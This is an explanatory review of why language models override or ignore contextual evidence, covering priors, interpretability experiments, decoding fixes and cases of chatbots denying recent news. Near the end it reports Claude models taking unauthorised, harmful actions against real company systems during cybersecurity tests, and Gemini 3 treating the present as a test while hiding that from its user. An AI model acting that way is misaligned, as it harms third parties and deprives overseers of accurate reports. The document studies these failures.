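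Whether such a prior reduces error depends on how accurate it is, how much it counts for and how much data there is. Suppose the task is to estimate an average from n observations with variance σ², and the prior is off by an amount b and counts as w observations. Combining the two gives a lower expected squared error than using the data alone when

b² < σ² × (2/w + 1/n)

Suppose recovery times vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10 days, and a prior estimate of the average is off by 5 days and given the same weight as data from 10 patients. With data from 5 patients, adding the prior reduces the expected squared error of the estimated average from 20 to about 13. With 20 patients, the prior leaves the expected error unchanged. With 50, it raises the error slightly, from 2 to about 2.1.

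An inaccurate prior does much more damage when it is weighted too heavily. By one measure, Llama-3.1-8B's prior carried as much weight as 887 coin tosses. When the evidence is 100 tosses of a fair coin, a prior that strong improves the estimate only if it is within about 6 percentage points of the truth. A prior with the weight of 7 tosses can be off by 27 points and still improve the estimate.

Each term in the formula corresponds to a condition under which a learned heuristic is likely to help. The term b is usually small when the structure is familiar, such as the link between a city's fame and its size, but it is large when a theory borrowed from Tetris is applied to a game designed to resemble nothing else. Scarce data makes 1/n large, so even a rough prior is better than none. A reasoner that can notice its prior failing can reduce w before the prior does much harm, as Schema does when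 a program's prediction doesn't match the game. This last condition is the hardest to meet with small data sets. Someone with 50 patients can set 10 aside to check whether the prior improves predictions, but someone with 5 can't spare enough for a useful check.

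## Experiments on training data and model internals

Prompts can only partly distinguish a model that ignored the evidence from one that misread it. Researchers who can train or edit the model have more direct methods. If they choose its training data, they know which expectations it could have learned. If they edit one part of the network and keep the prompt the same, any change in the answer comes from the edit. Nearly all these experiments use small models because they require this level of access. An edit can also put the network into a state that no real prompt would produce, so it may show what a component can do but not what it normally does.

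### Worlds where correlation points the wrong way

Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients, and its doctors give a drug mostly to those who are severely ill:

| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Severely ill | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |

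The drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points in both groups, but the patients who took it recovered less often overall because more of them were severely ill. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the drug does harm. If the doctors had instead chosen at random who got it, about 65 percent would have recovered with the drug and 55 percent without it.

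In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small language models from scratch on artificial worlds made of numbers. In each of 50 test worlds, a hidden variable has the same role as severity, and two other variables, X and Y, tend to move in opposite directions even though raising X raises Y. A prompt contains a few records from the world, and the model must predict what Y will be if someone sets X to a certain value. Observational records, like the hospital's files, list what happened when nobody interfered. Interventional records, like the results of a randomised trial, list what happened after someone set X.

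Xun asked about five values of X in each world and checked whether the predicted Y rose with X, as it should, stayed nearly flat or fell:

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Nearly flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the last row are about as many as chance would produce, because the records are noisy enough that even a perfect reader would get the direction wrong in roughly 9 percent of worlds.

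Each row comes from a separately trained model that had seen the same kind of prompt in training, so the table can't show whether the training or the records in the prompt caused the reversals. To separate the two, Xun took the model trained on both kinds of record and deleted the observational ones from its prompts. Without retraining, it got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. That is a small sample, but a larger test gave a similar result. When zeros replaced the observational figures, the same model was right in 25 of 33 worlds, compared with 16 with the real figures, and its reversals fell from nine to one. Doubling the number of interventional records did not help.

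The 29 reversals in the first row aren't clearly a fault in reasoning. If there is a hidden variable and every record is observational, nothing in the prompt reveals the true direction. Xun notes that correlation gives the right answer for most pairs of variables in these worlds, so following it is a sensible guess. The 19 reversals in the second row are more clearly a fault, because those prompts also showed what happened when someone changed X.

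In Xun's mixed prompts, one kind of evidence in the context suppresses another, whereas a prior that overrides evidence is stored in the model's weights. When a model reports four legs on a five-legged dog, for example, no edit to the prompt can delete its expectation that dogs have four. Training also contributes to the failure in Xun's prompts, because it taught the model how much each kind of record should count. But removing the misleading records is enough to restore the right answer, provided someone knows which ones they are.

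The models tested had about 26 million parameters and a vocabulary of 41 symbols, so it's unclear how far the result applies to ordinary language models. Xun repeated the test with models of 930 million parameters. The one given both kinds of record still reversed 14 of 44 worlds, while the one given only interventions reversed 3 of 50. However, the interventions-only model's predictions were nearly flat in 33 of its 50 worlds, so the larger models seem to have learned the task less well.

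### An expectation that survived retraining

Xun's models also learned a prior in the usual sense. The effect that mattered was positive in every training world, and the models came to expect positive effects elsewhere. Xun converted 50 worlds from CLadder, a causal reasoning benchmark, into the same format. The true effect was negative in 27 of them, but the two models trained with interventional records predicted a positive effect in 24 and 25 of those, an error rate of about 90 percent. The records were weak evidence, but an ideal reader would have mistaken the sign only 19 to 45 percent of the time.

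To try to correct the bias, Xun retrained on worlds where half the effects are negative. On new worlds like those used in training, the interventional-only model's predicted effects rose from 18 to 74 percent of their true size. But the bias hardly changed on CLadder, where the original model had added about 0.23 to its predicted effects regardless of the evidence and the retrained one added about 0.21.

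A developer who tested the retrained model only on worlds like those in its training data would have concluded that the bias was gone. The model trained only on observational prompts never had the bias, so something about learning from interventions produces it. Xun could not identify what that is.

### Heads for memory and heads for context

Other researchers examine trained models to find the parts that determine whether an answer comes from memory or context. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds to a long list of numbers kept at each position in the text. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions into the current one. The list at the last position determines the next word. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy the activity at one place from the first run into the second. If the second run's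 answer changes from "London" to "Warsaw", the copied activity was enough to change it.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for attention heads that favour either the prompt or memorised facts. They used the prompt about Poland and London that Fouilhé and colleagues later repeated in other models. Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital 26 percent of the time and the memorised one 43 percent. One of its 384 heads consistently promoted memorised capitals. Multiplying that head's output by −0.7 raised false answers to 86 percent and reduced memorised ones to 4 percent. Strengthening the head raised memorised answers only to 50 percent.

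A negative multiplier makes the head work against the memorised capital instead of just switching the head off, so the 86 percent overstates how much the model normally depends on it. "Capital-city head" might also be a better name than "memory head", because the head mainly promotes geographical words and the same setting failed on a broader set of facts, where memorised and false answers both became rarer and invalid answers became more common.

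Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced the conflict through GPT-2 small with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model favoured the answer given in the prompt (here "Google") over the memorised one ("Apple") in 96 percent of cases, which is arguably correct after the word "redefine". The most active attention heads all read from the position of "Google", whichever answer they supported. Those that supported "Apple" did so mainly by suppressing "Google".

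*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) ranked attention heads by their influence on the answer from the model's memory and on the answer from the context, and called the top 5 percent for each "memory heads" and "context heads". If the labels were stable, a developer could switch off whichever group drew on the less trustworthy source.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025; not the Li teams cited earlier) found that the roles of attention heads aren't stable. The researchers picked four influential heads in Gemma-2b. After a one-sentence false claim, switching off any of the four raised the probability of the false answer by 11 to 18 percentage points. After a fluent passage making the same kind of false claim, switching off two of them still raised it, by 4 and 8 points, but switching off the other two lowered it by 13 and 17. The paper calls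 all four "context heads", although a head whose removal makes the false answer more likely would seem to promote the answer from memory. Under either label, the effect of two of the four heads reversed when the wording of the evidence changed.

Edits that help separately can also interfere with each other. With a fluent false passage in the prompt, the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the best head raised this to 0.12 and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to early edits changing the input to later heads. Their own method, which still requires someone to decide beforehand which source to favour, runs the model twice. It saves the output of a few reliable heads on the first run and adds scaled copies of it on the second. They report that this almost completely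 reverses the preference for the passage.

Attention heads may be less specialised in newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced Ortu's main results in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialisation in Llama-3.1-8B. Jeripity Venkata treats the labels as a head's dominant function, not its only one, which fits these results better. Xun's patching experiments also failed to trace the effect to a small set of heads. Replacing the activity at the observational records in one early or middle layer restored the right direction almost completely, while replacing the eight most promising components recovered about 20 percent, which could be due to chance.

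### Conflicts within memory

A model can also hold conflicting facts in its memory. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models on short biographies of invented people. A thousand of these people had two biographies that named different universities or employers. For comparison, they also trained copies of the models without the contradictory versions.

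In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both versions' next-word predictions became steadily more certain in a similar way until about layer 40. After that, predictions became almost completely certain in the version with consistent biographies and less certain in the other. The pattern was similar in all four models. Replacing the output of one late attention layer flipped GPT-2 XL's answer for 21 to 24 percent of the invented people, but such edits worked considerably less well on real facts. Pham and colleagues found no heads that settle conflicts in general and suggest that separate circuits may hold the competing facts.

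Conflicts between memory and context also seem to appear late in the network. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which translates a layer's activity into words as if that layer were the last. In all the model families they tested, the memorised and false capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network. However, the logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable, and the model may have determined it in an earlier layer.

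### How a proposed answer takes over

Kawada and Kellis used interventions to trace a wrong proposed answer through the network on the arithmetic problems described earlier. Before any message proposed Llama-3.1-8B's most common error, that error was already the model's leading candidate on 48 percent of the problems, while the right answer led on 13 percent. After a message proposed the error, the error led on 98 percent. The proposal worked mainly by promoting the error, and the right answer's rank hardly changed.

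To find where in the model the proposal takes over, they patched the position of the proposed number in the prompt and the position where the model is about to answer. Patching the proposed number's position had more effect on the answer in early layers, while patching the answer position had more effect in late layers. On average, the two effects were equal 79 percent of the way through Llama-3.1-8B and 81 percent of the way through Qwen3-8B. The shift between positions was not a clean switch, and patching the answer position changed which answer Llama preferred on only 19 percent of the problems.

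A second method blocks later positions from reading the proposed number. In seven models, doing this between 62 and 88 percent of the way through the network removed 39 to 71 percent of the proposal's effect. The influence lies in a similar place in several model families, which makes the 80 percent figure more convincing than results from two models alone would.

Llama adopted the proposed number 86 percent of the time, but only 33 percent of the time when the same number appeared in the same place as part of an unrelated problem, so it was not copying just any number in its input. In Qwen3-8B, the unrelated number got a larger boost than the proposed one.

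The researchers then looked for an internal sign that a proposal fails a check, such as the last-digit check that rules out 138 but not 137 in the earlier calculator example. A probe distinguished proposals that fail such a check from those that pass with 84 percent accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and 75 percent in Gemma-4-E4B. Guessing would be right about half the time. Steering Gemma along the direction that separates the two groups raised the rate at which it adopted proposals from 37 to 53 percent, but steering Llama the same way had almost no effect at any layer.

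So Llama represents the failed check at least as clearly as Gemma does, but the representation doesn't seem to affect its answer. This is stronger evidence than the fifth-leg probes, because here the researchers also changed the signal and observed the effect. But it covers only one narrow check, and Llama might use other signs of error that lie along different directions.

Llama's written judgments of the proposals were not a reliable guide either. Before answering, it labeled the proposed value correct on 58 of 60 problems. An edit to its internal activity then stopped it from adopting the value on any problem. When asked again after answering, it labeled all 60 values incorrect, compared with 31 without the edit. The second judgment therefore followed the answer and was not the reason for it.

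### Amplifying the passage

One family of remedies leaves the weights alone and changes how the model picks each word. The best known, context-aware decoding, computes the next word's probabilities twice, with the passage and without it, and exaggerates the difference. In the notation of Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, the new probability of a word y is

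q(y) ∝ p_ctx(y) × [p_ctx(y) / p_pri(y)]^α

where p_ctx is the probability with the passage, p_pri the probability without it, and α a strength that the developer sets. Rearranging gives

q(y) ∝ p_pri(y) × [p_ctx(y) / p_pri(y)]^(1 + α)

The ratio in brackets is how much the passage changed the word's probability. Ordinary decoding applies that change once, and with α = 1 the method applies it twice.

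Suppose a model gives odds of 99 to 1 that a minister is still in office, and a correct report of her replacement lowers them to 3 to 1. The report has divided the odds by 33, which isn't enough to change the answer. The method divides them by 33 again, which gives 11 to 1 for the new minister and corrects the error. The same arithmetic applies if the model starts at 99 to 1 for Paris, the right answer, and reads a false passage supporting Lyon. The method then makes the model answer "Lyon", when it would otherwise have kept "Paris" at 3 to 1.

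Amplification therefore makes sense for a model that gives passages too little weight. When a model already discounts its prior, as the evidence-integration law describes, amplification makes the problem worse by reducing the prior's weight further. With α = 1, a prior weight of 0.4 becomes 2 × 0.4 − 1, or −0.2, so the more plausible an answer was under the prior, the more probability it loses.

Published assessments of the method differ. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) credits it with a significant improvement in faithfulness to the context. *CoCoA* (2025) says that it helps when the conflict is strong but overcorrects when passage and memory agree. Jiang and colleagues found no benefit at all. They first asked each model every question in three wordings to establish what it knew, then supplied a correct or a false passage.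 These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the truth under ordinary decoding, context-aware decoding with α = 1, and an adaptive method of their own:

| Model | Decoding | Model wrong, passage right | Model right, passage false | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| | Context-aware | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| | Adaptive | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
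| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 91.3 | 5.3 | 82.8 |
| | Context-aware | 70.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| | Adaptive | 88.0 | 22.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| | Context-aware | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| | Adaptive | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | Ordinary | 86.5 | 1.8 | 93.8 |
| | Context-aware | 66.0 | 0.5 | 72.5 |
| | Adaptive | 84.3 | 17.0 | 93.8 |

The models had nearly always followed the false passages already, so amplification had few right answers left to change. It lowered accuracy more when the passages were correct, partly because of how the answers were formatted. Llama-3-8B tended to run on, copying a whole sentence where the expected answer was "Sudan", and Qwen2.5-7B stopped early, giving "Greenland" for "Greenland shark". Exact matching marks both wrong, although the first contains the right answer. Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores or scraps of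 web pages, as one would expect from a formula that favors words that are improbable without the passage.

The trade-off remains at milder settings. Replacing the exponent 1 + α with a number below 1 gives a result between the model's answer with the passage and its answer without it. With an exponent of 0.75, Llama-3-8B adopted 71 percent of the corrections and kept its right answer against 18 percent of the false passages. With an exponent of zero, where the passage has no influence, it adopted 2 percent of the corrections and kept its right answer against 92 percent of the false passages.

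The adaptive method chooses a new exponent for each word. If the model's top-ranked next word is more probable with the passage than without it, the method amplifies the passage's influence. Otherwise, it moves back towards the prior. Wu and colleagues compared confidences in a similar way on ClashEval. As the table shows, the adaptive method rescued 16 to 33 percent of the right answers from false passages, but three of the four models adopted slightly fewer corrections. On Natural Questions, where the passages were correct, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 60 to 48 percent. Confidence is a poor guide to truth when a false passage is well written, which may be why most false passages still overrode the right answers.

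*Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) lists many more variants, including some that abstain. These methods need the model's word probabilities, so outside developers can't apply them to a service that returns only text.

### Training on altered passages and flagging conflicts

Developers can also train a model to follow the passages it is given by including counterfactual passages, like those of Longpre and colleagues, and counting the substituted answer as correct. They can include irrelevant passages too, so that the model learns to ignore them. This method risks teaching the model to repeat false context, since every counterfactual example rewards it for saying something untrue.

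*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *LUMOS*) compared one such method, KAFT, with plain prompting on three models and two question sets. With KAFT, correct passages filled gaps in the model's knowledge more often, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but a score for being misled by false passages also rose by 3.5 to 4.5 points. If a higher score means the model was misled more, as its label suggests, the training did more harm than good.

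The label may be wrong, though. The table marks lower scores as better, but it highlights some of the highest scores as the best results, and the text describes those scores as the lowest. If higher scores are better, KAFT made the models slightly more resistant to false passages. The study therefore can't establish whether this kind of training makes models easier to mislead with false context.

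The same problem affects the study's own method, which is meant to make conflicts visible before the model answers. Two small networks score whether the passage is on the question's topic and whether it is factually consistent with it. A third score estimates whether the model could answer unaided. The system feeds all three scores to the model as extra inputs, and developers can inspect them. The scores correlated fairly well with human judgements of conflict (0.69), and the system ran at 94 percent of normal speed.

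The method detected conflicts better than plain prompting, scoring 84.3 out of 100 against 71.2. It also improved the use of correct passages by 26 to 28 points, more than the 21.4 the paper states. The paper reports that false passages overrode correct knowledge less often, by 29.3 points, but the relevant score in the table rises by 37 to 43. Read literally, the table would mean that the method made this problem much worse. The reversed label is a likelier explanation, but it doesn't produce the reported 29.3 either.

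Ye and colleagues' findings on the third score may be more useful. When the score was below 0.3, meaning that the model probably couldn't answer unaided, the model switched to the passage's answer about 42 percent of the time. When the score was above 0.7, it switched 4 percent of the time. They propose trusting memory above 0.7 and examining the passage otherwise. This rule would keep a model from accepting false passages about well-known facts, but it would also make the model reject a correct report that a well-known fact has changed.

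## Reports from use: models that deny the date or recent events

Users of commercial chatbots have reported models rejecting correct information about changes that happened after their training. In the best-known cases, from November 2025 to January 2026, chatbots denied that the year was 2025, that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, and that a Venezuelan politician had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The chatbots had very different evidence available in these three cases.

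### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces his account, in which the model denied that it was 2025. When he responded with articles and images from that year, it called them fakes, accused him of making them with generative AI, and listed supposed signs of forgery in real Wikipedia entries and Google Image Search thumbnails.

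Karpathy later realised that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini searched the web and conceded that its "internal clock was wrong", according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*.

Some of this was defensible, because all the earlier material had reached the model through Karpathy, and a user can fabricate articles and pictures. Search results are much harder for a user to fake, so they should count for more, as tool results did in Kawada and Kellis's tests.

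It's harder to defend how much proof the model needed for such an ordinary claim. After training a model, companies test and release it, and people then use it for a year or more. Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2024, and models typically reach the public at least six months after their data ends. Before the user types anything, the model should be nearly certain that the date is mid-2025 or later, and should treat a claim that it's still 2024 as surprising. So the prior itself seems to have been wrong.

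The cause is uncertain. After the search, Gemini's output attributed its error about the date to training data that ended in 2024. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because a model can't inspect its own training. Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If that prompt contained a 2024 date, the model had evidence for 2024 in addition to its prior from training.

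### The capture of Maduro

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. US Eastern time that day, Wired asked Perplexity, an AI search service, and the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the two worst replies. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen", said Maduro was still in power, and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had caused a mix-up. Perplexity also rejected the premise and said that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

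ChatGPT had far less evidence than Gemini had in Karpathy's test. The user gave it no article or photograph, only a question worded as if the capture had happened.

Still, a question's premise is evidence, and its strength depends on how much more often people would ask the question if the premise were true than if it were false. This version of ChatGPT had training data up to September 2024. Suppose the odds at that point were 1,000 to 1 against the United States capturing Maduro within 16 months. Suppose also that people would ask this question 1,000 times as often if the capture had happened, since otherwise only pranksters and the badly misinformed would ask it. The odds after reading the question are then even. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the sensible response is to look it up, or at least to admit that the training data can't settle it. Even if the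 capture remained unlikely, data from 2024 could not support a confident statement about who held power in January 2026.

Wired described the errors as expected, given the models' knowledge cutoffs. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference was probably whether ChatGPT searched. Searching takes time and computing power, so the products use automated routing to choose which questions need it. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it.

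This seems right about the immediate cause, but the prior still matters because it supplies the answer when no search runs. It may also affect whether a search runs, since a model that is confident nothing happened is less likely to check, much like the model that took an unfamiliar game for Flood-It.

The comparison also can't show how often ChatGPT failed to search that Saturday. OpenAI could have adjusted the routing after Wired's story, and by Monday the capture had dominated the news for two days.

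### Blaming the newspaper

*Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes a third case, in which Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had received the prize. ChatGPT replied that she hadn't, and that Earp was probably thinking of the Sakharov Prize, a European Parliament award that she won in 2024. He then pasted in a sentence from that week's New York Times mentioning her Nobel. ChatGPT answered that the newspaper had made an error, probably by confusing the two prizes, and ought to correct it.

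One user's conversation is almost no evidence of how often ChatGPT does this, but the replies Earp copied out show what kind of mistake it was. ChatGPT accepted that the newspaper had printed the sentence and concluded that the newspaper was wrong. It didn't suggest that Earp had invented the quotation, so distrust of users can't excuse the answer.

The two main explanations for the conflict were that a major newspaper had misreported the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, or that the prize was awarded after the model's training data ended. The second is much more likely, because the committee normally awards the prize every year, so any model in use for long enough will lack at least one winner in its training data. The fact about the Sakharov Prize, though true, probably made things worse because it let the model explain the newspaper's sentence without giving up its prior.

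Most other complaints are less detailed than this. Storyboard18 mentions people on X who had similar trouble convincing chatbots of facts such as the identity of political leaders. Posts like these rarely include the system prompt, the settings or the whole conversation, and hardly anyone posts when a chatbot gets the date right.

### Why doubt is sometimes right

Fabricated news is common enough that a model should question some of what users show it. Maduro's capture was real, but it led to many fabrications. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that widely shared photographs of him under armed guard were fake. PolitiFact found AI-generated videos about the capture in which Venezuelan flags had the wrong number of stars.

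If a user had shown a model one of those photographs, the model could have correctly called it fake but still been wrong to conclude that the capture never happened. People also forge pictures of real events, so a fake picture is weak evidence about whether the event happened. In Karpathy's test, the model made a different error, finding signs of forgery in genuine material.

A knowledge cutoff also makes true news look false. If a war began two years before the cutoff, the training data would cover it extensively, so it is reasonable for a model with no trace of such a war to deny that it took place. If the war began after the cutoff, the model would have no trace of it whether or not it happened, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and the absence is not evidence against the war. Distinguishing the two cases requires a rough estimate of when the training data ends and what the date is now.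 Questions about who holds political office are especially difficult because, in the experiments with altered documents, models were harder to correct through context on facts that change over time.

### Two versions of the current year

An August 2026 Stanford study, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, suggests that models may not represent the date consistently. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used two methods to measure which year models treat as current. One was to ask the models using ten prompts, such as a request for a story about the current year that begins by naming it.

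The other method used grammar. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and should favour "will", "is" or "are" after "In 2040 there". The researchers defined the year implied by the model's verb tenses as the first one for which the present and future forms together were more probable than the past forms.

In 13 base models, the year implied by the grammar test differed from the end of the training data by about 10 months on average. An older method, which estimates the cutoff from how well a model predicts text, was off by 2.7 years. Some error was unavoidable because the grammar test measures only whole years. Eight models implied a year that was too early, four implied the right year, and one was a year late. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so training data probably contains relatively little about the last months it covers.

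That might also explain a complaint by the programmer Simon Willison, cited by van Adrichem and colleagues. In September 2025, a Google model's reply to him placed December 2024 in the future, although the model's documented cutoff was June 2025.

When two OLMo2 base models with data up to 2023 were asked the year directly, their answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model and the stage of training. After fine-tuning on sample dialogues, both consistently answered 2023. The stated year then roughly matched the implied year, so a developer could easily assume that both came from the same place in the model.

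Trying to change the year showed that they don't. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on eight versions of the same dialogues, each with its years shifted by a different fixed amount:

| Target year | Year the model stated | Year its verb tenses implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
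| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

The stated year was within a year of every target, but the implied year matched in only one of the eight models. The models for 2041 and 2058 came close, but their near misses probably don't reflect a coherent new sense of the date. Across all the years tested, their tenses fitted the target worse than choosing between past and future at random would have.

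Giving the year in the system prompt had even less effect on tense. A version of OLMo2-1B trained to use such prompts stated the right year for 94.6 percent of 351 target years, but its tenses implied the right year for 1.7 percent. The best of the other models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, stated the right year every time and implied it 53 percent of the time. Editing the weights directly could move the implied year to within six years of each of the eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

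A prompt that says it is 2025 may therefore change the year a model gives without changing everything else it expects. That would fit Gemini's behaviour, but the study doesn't test whether a model with an outdated implied year is more likely to reject news. There is also some reason to doubt that the two are closely linked. When the researchers named an event instead of a year, such as the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, the OLMo2 models mostly used the past tense even though the event was still to come. Verb tense may reflect patterns around written years more than a general sense of what has happened.

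### Expecting to be in a test

Some models go further and treat the present as a test or as fiction. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported on the forum LessWrong that Gemini 3 did this while editing her work. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes her examples. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model's reasoning described this as an implied future date and treated her newsletter as fiction. The reasoning also expressed doubt that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that summer, was real. The model then returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

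Blair also asked the model how likely it was to be in a simulated environment, and its answer was often 99 percent or more. On a casual coding task, its estimates of the chance that it was in an evaluation ranged from 10 to 65 percent. Blair suspects that Google trained it too heavily on tests, so that it learned to expect them everywhere.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. While Google was collecting Gemini's training data, any text set in late 2025 had to be a forecast, a plan or a story. A model could learn from that alone to treat a late-2025 date as a sign of something hypothetical. Prompts that contain no clue to the date could separate the two explanations, because only a model that expects tests in general should still suspect one. The coding task seems to be evidence of such an expectation, but the system prompt may have included a date, and asking the model for the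 probability of a test suggests the idea to it.

Access to search doesn't always remove the suspicion. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* gives one user's examples from February 2026, when Gemini 3 Pro could search the web. When the user asked who led the Department of War, the model's reasoning treated real news from 2026 as a sign of satire or an alternate reality, though the model still named the right person. In another case, the reasoning called real search results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that the model was being tested. The user says the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the evidence usually prevailed, though the model wasted a lot of reasoning.

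The consequences can be much worse when a model is acting instead of answering questions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Training was therefore not the only possible source of the models' false belief, since prompts are normally reliable. The models were also right that they were in a test, though they were wrong about how far it extended.

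Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth and found that two of the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In its main comparison, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the tool results that the model had received during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning after about 1 percent of its actions.

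Some of that gap is legitimate. Suppose that statements like the one in the prompt are right 999 times in 1,000, and that a fresh copy without the prompt starts from even odds between "real" and "simulated". A result ten times as likely to come from a real system should leave the copy at 10 to 1 for "real" and the original model at about 100 to 1 for "simulated". Both would have updated correctly. In its earlier account, from July, Anthropic makes the related point that realistic targets are common in such tests and don't prove much.

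But three independent results of that strength would have brought the original model to about even odds, and it received hundreds of results. They weren't fully independent, since one very elaborate simulation could have produced them all. Even so, a careful reasoner should have become much less sure over time. But when Anthropic paused the record at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, the answers mostly became less likely to acknowledge that they might. Soon after the model had committed to a harmful plan, up to 88 percent of its answers did so. Much later that share was close to zero, though it partly recovered near the end.

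The second model, an internal research model, tested whether the internet was real. It interpreted 31 percent of the results as signs of a real system, compared with 66 percent when a fresh copy saw them separately. In reruns of that stretch, it wrongly concluded 75 percent of the time that the internet was simulated. The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

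It isn't clear that the belief in a simulation caused the harm. At one point in Mythos 5's record, Anthropic added stronger evidence that the surroundings were real. The model then said its target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from 11 percent, but it still went on acting outside the test environment in about 45 percent, the same as before. If the belief had caused the actions, weakening it should have reduced them. The model abandoned its original route only when explicitly told that the system was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

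In July, Anthropic said the incidents happened because the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It looked for a root cause in training but found none. Signs of biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on.

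In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. That was true, so the result can't show how well they would recognise a real system.

### From cases to rates and causes

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure occurs. Karpathy's account, for example, shows that a leading model can reject the correct date even after seeing news that supports it.

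Users' posts can't show how often a failure occurs, because they never include the number of times it could have happened and didn't. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity, but dividing the four known incidents by 481 million would not give a useful rate, because it's unknown how many of those runs gave a model both internet access and a reason to doubt that the access was real.

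The cause of Gemini's denial of the year is hard to determine. It could have come from a poor prior about the date, an outdated system prompt, a tendency to discount what users say, too much training on tests, or a general tendency to answer instead of admitting ignorance. On one test of factual knowledge, when Gemini 3 Pro didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88 percent of the time instead of declining.

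A controlled experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could give one model real and fabricated articles about events before and after its training cutoff, presenting each article as either a user's message or a search result. They could run the test with and without the correct date in the system prompt. If the model mainly discounts claims from users, it would accept an article as a search result that it had rejected as a user's message. If it misjudges the current date, it would judge articles about older events well but reject those about recent events from either source. If adding the correct date fixed this, an outdated prompt could have caused the original failure.
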